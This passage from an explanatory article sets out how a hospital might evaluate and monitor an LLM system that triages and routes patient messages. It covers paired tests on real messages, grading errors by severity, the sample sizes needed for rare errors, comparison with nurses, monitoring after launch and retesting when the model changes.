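These results support selective review, but they don't show that it would catch wrong specialties, because the test covered only urgency. The two researchers also set the correct answers without clinicians, and most of the models were small or old, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. None of the four leading models rated an emergency two or more levels too low, but there were only 26 emergencies, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as 11%. A hospital would need a larger test before letting any self-care answers through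 without a check.

### What to ask for before use

A hospital should begin with paired results on its own patients' messages, using the exact model version, instructions and department list it plans to use. These results should include the pull rate and the scores on control cases. Scores on edited cases are a poor substitute for results on patients' own messages. Sivanathan and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,298 members of the public in which LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of written scenarios, but in fewer than 34.5% of cases when people described the problem in their own words.

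Clinicians should then grade each error by its likely consequence, from a wasted visit to a danger to life. A system that makes 50 errors, all of which send patients with rashes to cardiology, may be safer than one that makes 20 errors, five of which send heart patients to orthopaedics. The test must also be large enough to detect rare errors. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 messages leads to a dangerous error, a hospital would need to test about 3,000 messages and find no dangerous errors.

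A hospital should also compare the system with the people who do the job now. Yang and colleagues offer a good model, because the doctors who judged the recommendations didn't know whether a nurse or the software had made them. The comparison should cover every department suggested, not just the first choice. In their study, the software's first choice was nearly as good as the nurses', but the doctors judged 8.5% of all its suggestions wrong, compared with 2.0% of the nurses'. The hospital should also include patients who have no specific symptoms and those who need immediate treatment, since the study left out both groups.

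After launch, the hospital should count how many patients the first specialist redirects, and how many need emergency care soon after receiving routine advice. Yang and colleagues tracked the share of bookings cancelled, which fell to 3.53% from 3.83% in the same weeks a year earlier. Cancellations are easy to count, but patients cancel for many reasons, and the figure excludes those who keep an appointment with the wrong specialist.

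Nurses should also check a random sample of the cases that the review rule lets through. In the invented example, 500 of those cases would contain about five errors, which is enough to show that the rule misses some errors but too few to estimate precisely how many. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, as Gaber and colleagues described it in 2025, classes emergency triage systems as high-risk and requires monitoring after launch and reports of serious incidents.

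Basu warns that the same chatbot could behave differently on a newer model. When a supplier changes the model, the hospital should therefore repeat the paired test before the new version advises patients.
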